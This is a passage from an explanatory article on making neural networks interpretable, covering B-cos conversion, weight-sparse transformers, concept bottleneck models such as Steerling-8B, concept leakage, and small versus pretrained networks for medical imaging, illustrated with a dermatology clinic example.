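|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Across 12 ImageNet classifiers, the converted networks were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and their maps were about as good. They reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Five were more accurate than the ordinary networks they started from, one was equally accurate and six were less accurate. Most of these differences were small, but one ResNet-50 fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. Some of the gains may come from the additional training.

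These 12 networks were first trained on the same ImageNet task, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of broader training. It does show that a network trained in the ordinary, opaque way can become easier to explain later. A ResNet-50 that started from DINO's self-supervised weights also reached 77.0%, compared with 75.9% for the B-cos version trained from scratch.

Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP model by training it to reproduce the original's image representations. Its maps located objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original, and it remained competitive at classifying images without further training. But maps of the model's ordinary score were still quite spread out. The sharpest maps came from giving extra weight to the parts of the image that best matched the prompt, so they explain a reweighted score rather than the ordinary one.

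### Removing most of the connections

A cleaner map doesn't explain how a network computes its answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI tried to simplify the computation itself by training language models in which most weights must be zero. If a unit could take input from 1,000 others but only ten of those weights are nonzero, a researcher has only ten connections to explain. Sparsity also makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many units, because each extra unit needs its own connections.

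The team compared sparse models with ordinary, dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, it removed as many components as possible while keeping the model's performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Disabling only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them. Many circuits were small enough to draw on a whiteboard, with units that corresponded to natural concepts.

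*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights. It succeeded for a large fraction of the weights in sparse models but not in dense ones. The explained weights include a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, which is the more informative result because weights of zero are trivial to explain.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making the weights sparser lowers capability. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team struggled to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In a post announcing the work, a team member called sparse models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever pretrain a leading model this way.

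The team may be able to use sparse models to explain dense ones instead. It trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the sparse model's representations and those of an existing dense model. Training makes the two models compatible enough that a mixture of their layers still predicts text well. The results are preliminary, and an explanation of the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if both work the same way.

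These experiments compare two ways of training a language model, so they don't show whether a task-specific network would have even smaller circuits. But they are evidence that learning from general text or code doesn't require a tangled mechanism, at least for simple behaviour in small models.

### Predicting through named concepts

Developers can also build a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on named concepts they have chosen and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. If the prediction step is linear, a doctor can check it by hand. Suppose the clinic's model gives a lesion 0.9 for "irregular border", 0.8 for "blue-white veil" and 0.3 for "hair", and the weights for melanoma are 2, 3 and 0. The melanoma score is 1.8 + 2.4 + 0 = 4.2. If the doctor sees no veil and sets that concept to zero, the melanoma score drops to 1.8.

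Training such a model originally required people to label the concepts as well as the answers. With 20 concepts, the clinic's 10,015 photographs would need about 200,000 additional labels. Foundation models can now do most of this work. A language model generates a list of phrases that might help identify melanoma, and CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each photograph by comparing their representations. The clinic then only has to fit the last layer to its diagnoses. In this respect, broad training makes an interpretable classifier easier to build, because a network trained only on lesions and seven diagnoses cannot score a new phrase.

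*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger list for text, built by the company Guide Labs. The company used a language model to generate about 500 million tags, such as "video-games" or "informational-guide", for 44 million short passages. It grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and description, and trained another model to recognise them. That model then labelled the more than one trillion tokens of text used to train Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model.

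### What "inherently interpretable" means for Steerling

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training makes certain explanations reliable. It sets five conditions and changes the usual way of training a language model to meet them:

| Condition | What it requires | What Guide Labs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in computing the output | It put a concept bottleneck just before the output |
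| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a concept or hides a word | It made the concepts' contributions simply add up |
| Validity | The model has met such changes in training | It trained the model to fill in hidden words |
| Interpretation | Each description fits what its concept encodes | It labelled the training text with concepts |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a minimum share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | It penalised whatever bypasses the concepts |

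For each possible next word y, the model's score is

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. A list of named concepts can't cover everything in a text, so the model also learns a set of "unknown" concepts without names. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts for each prediction.

The company says this doesn't make the whole model understandable. An ordinary transformer computes the concept scores, so the model has the same limit as the bird classifier in Rudin's paper.

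### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, varying the compute by a factor of about 1,000. With more compute, the models with a bottleneck improved on all four of the company's interpretability measures. They recognised concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder, separated named from unknown concepts more cleanly, and linked each named concept to more fitting words.

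The company used these small models to predict three of the measures for Steerling-8B in two ways, from total compute and from model size and amount of text separately. (A fourth, the error in recognising concepts, was 0.002 as predicted.)

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score that comes from concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
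| Fit between a concept's name and its words, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Dependence between named and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the last measure turned out better than predicted. It was better than the prediction based on compute, but far worse than the other prediction, even though that one had fitted the small models better.

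The company concludes that its models become easier to understand as they grow. The share of 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could explain in words. Larger models would also be expected to recognise concepts better, because this is a labelling task like any other. The improved fit between names and words is more interesting, since training didn't directly reward it. However, the fit improved mainly with the amount of training text, not with model size, and a language model rated it.

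The bottleneck made up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs found that adding it only slightly changed how fast the models' predictions improved with compute. On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those six had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the bottleneck may explain little of the gap. Its effect on performance at that size remains uncertain without an otherwise identical model that lacks it.

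### Does a concept score mean what its name says?

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is concept leakage, in which a concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the concept would have exactly the effect the explanation predicts, but the explanation would not mention that gender is part of the reason.

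Suppose the clinic's model scores every irregular border at 0.9 when the photograph contains a ruler and 0.6 when it doesn't. Both scores correctly indicate an irregular border. But if the border score has a weight of 10, the ruler adds 3 points to the melanoma score, and the doctor sees those points under "irregular border". The clinic could test for this by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and refitting the last layer. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had been using the differences removed by rounding, though some of them may be legitimate, such as how irregular the border is.

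The evidence from Steerling is mixed. The words most closely tied to a concept are usually, but not always, related to its name, with an average fit of 3.77 out of 5. A concept's direction can also affect unrelated words. When the company subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. It solved this by removing only the direction's positive effects. Steerling's training also discourages overlap between named and unknown concepts, but the penalty covers only linear relationships, so subtler leakage could remain.

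Another problem with CLIP's scores is that CLIP may not recognise the concept at all. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, the original CLIP model scored 52% at telling whether an image of tissue contained a tumour, when guessing would score about 50%. Their maps also showed that it failed to distinguish "left" from "right". CLIP would still give every lesion a score for a phrase such as "darker on the left side", and the clinic's last layer might use that score. A model trained on skin images, such as MONET, would probably give more accurate scores, but a dermatologist would still need to compare them with real lesions.

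Even accurate scores can change meaning after fine-tuning, as SENTECON's category scores did. A clinic that fine-tunes the encoder under a concept bottleneck should therefore recheck the concepts afterwards.

### Why not just use a small network?

The clinic could avoid these repairs by choosing the small network trained from scratch, if that network were accurate enough. Whether it is accurate enough seems to depend on the task and on which networks it is compared with.

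For brain scans, pretraining has been surprisingly unhelpful. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, compared foundation models with a convolutional network designed for brain scans and trained from scratch on each task. Across 41 combinations of task and scan type, the existing foundation models didn't consistently do better than this simple network. The researchers' own foundation model, pretrained on 1.55 million scans, did. It raised the average AUROC by 3.7%. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.)

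For images of the retina, pretraining helped on all four tasks that Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested. The table gives average accuracy:

| Task | Images | Pretrained | From scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories in cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 96.9% | 91.8% | 5.2 points |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 90.7% | 81.5% | 9.1 points |
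| Diabetic macular oedema (swelling) | 2,264 | 98.1% | 87.4% | 10.7 points |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 67.1% | 48.7% | 18.4 points |

These averages aren't quite a fair test, because the pretrained group included architectures that the researchers never trained from scratch. When they compared pretrained and untrained starts within one architecture, the gain varied widely between architectures. On macular oedema, pretraining raised the accuracy of a small transformer called SwinV2 from 79.0% to 99.2%, but raised a convolutional network's accuracy by only about 4 points.

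The choice of architecture may partly explain why the two studies differ. Three of the four architectures that Isztl and colleagues trained from scratch were transformers, which generally need more data than convolutional networks, whereas Huang and colleagues used a convolutional network suited to the task. A small network trained from scratch can rival a pretrained one, but a poor choice of architecture makes pretraining look more valuable than it is.

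Small networks can also be pretrained. On three of the four retinal tasks, networks with about 28 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, did at least as well as RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images with 303 million parameters. RETFound was better only at grading retinopathy, scoring 71.2% compared to 69.6% for the best small network. A hospital that wants a smaller model may therefore not have to give up the benefits of pretraining.

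On the clinic's lesions, the small network trained from scratch was about 9 points less accurate than a standard pretrained one. It is also a black box, so doctors still wouldn't have an explanation for its predictions. If the clinic wants reliable maps, it could convert a small pretrained network to B-cos form and probably keep most of its accuracy. A doctor could then see exactly how much each pixel added to the melanoma score, but not whether the network had responded to the pixel's colour or to its place in an irregular border.
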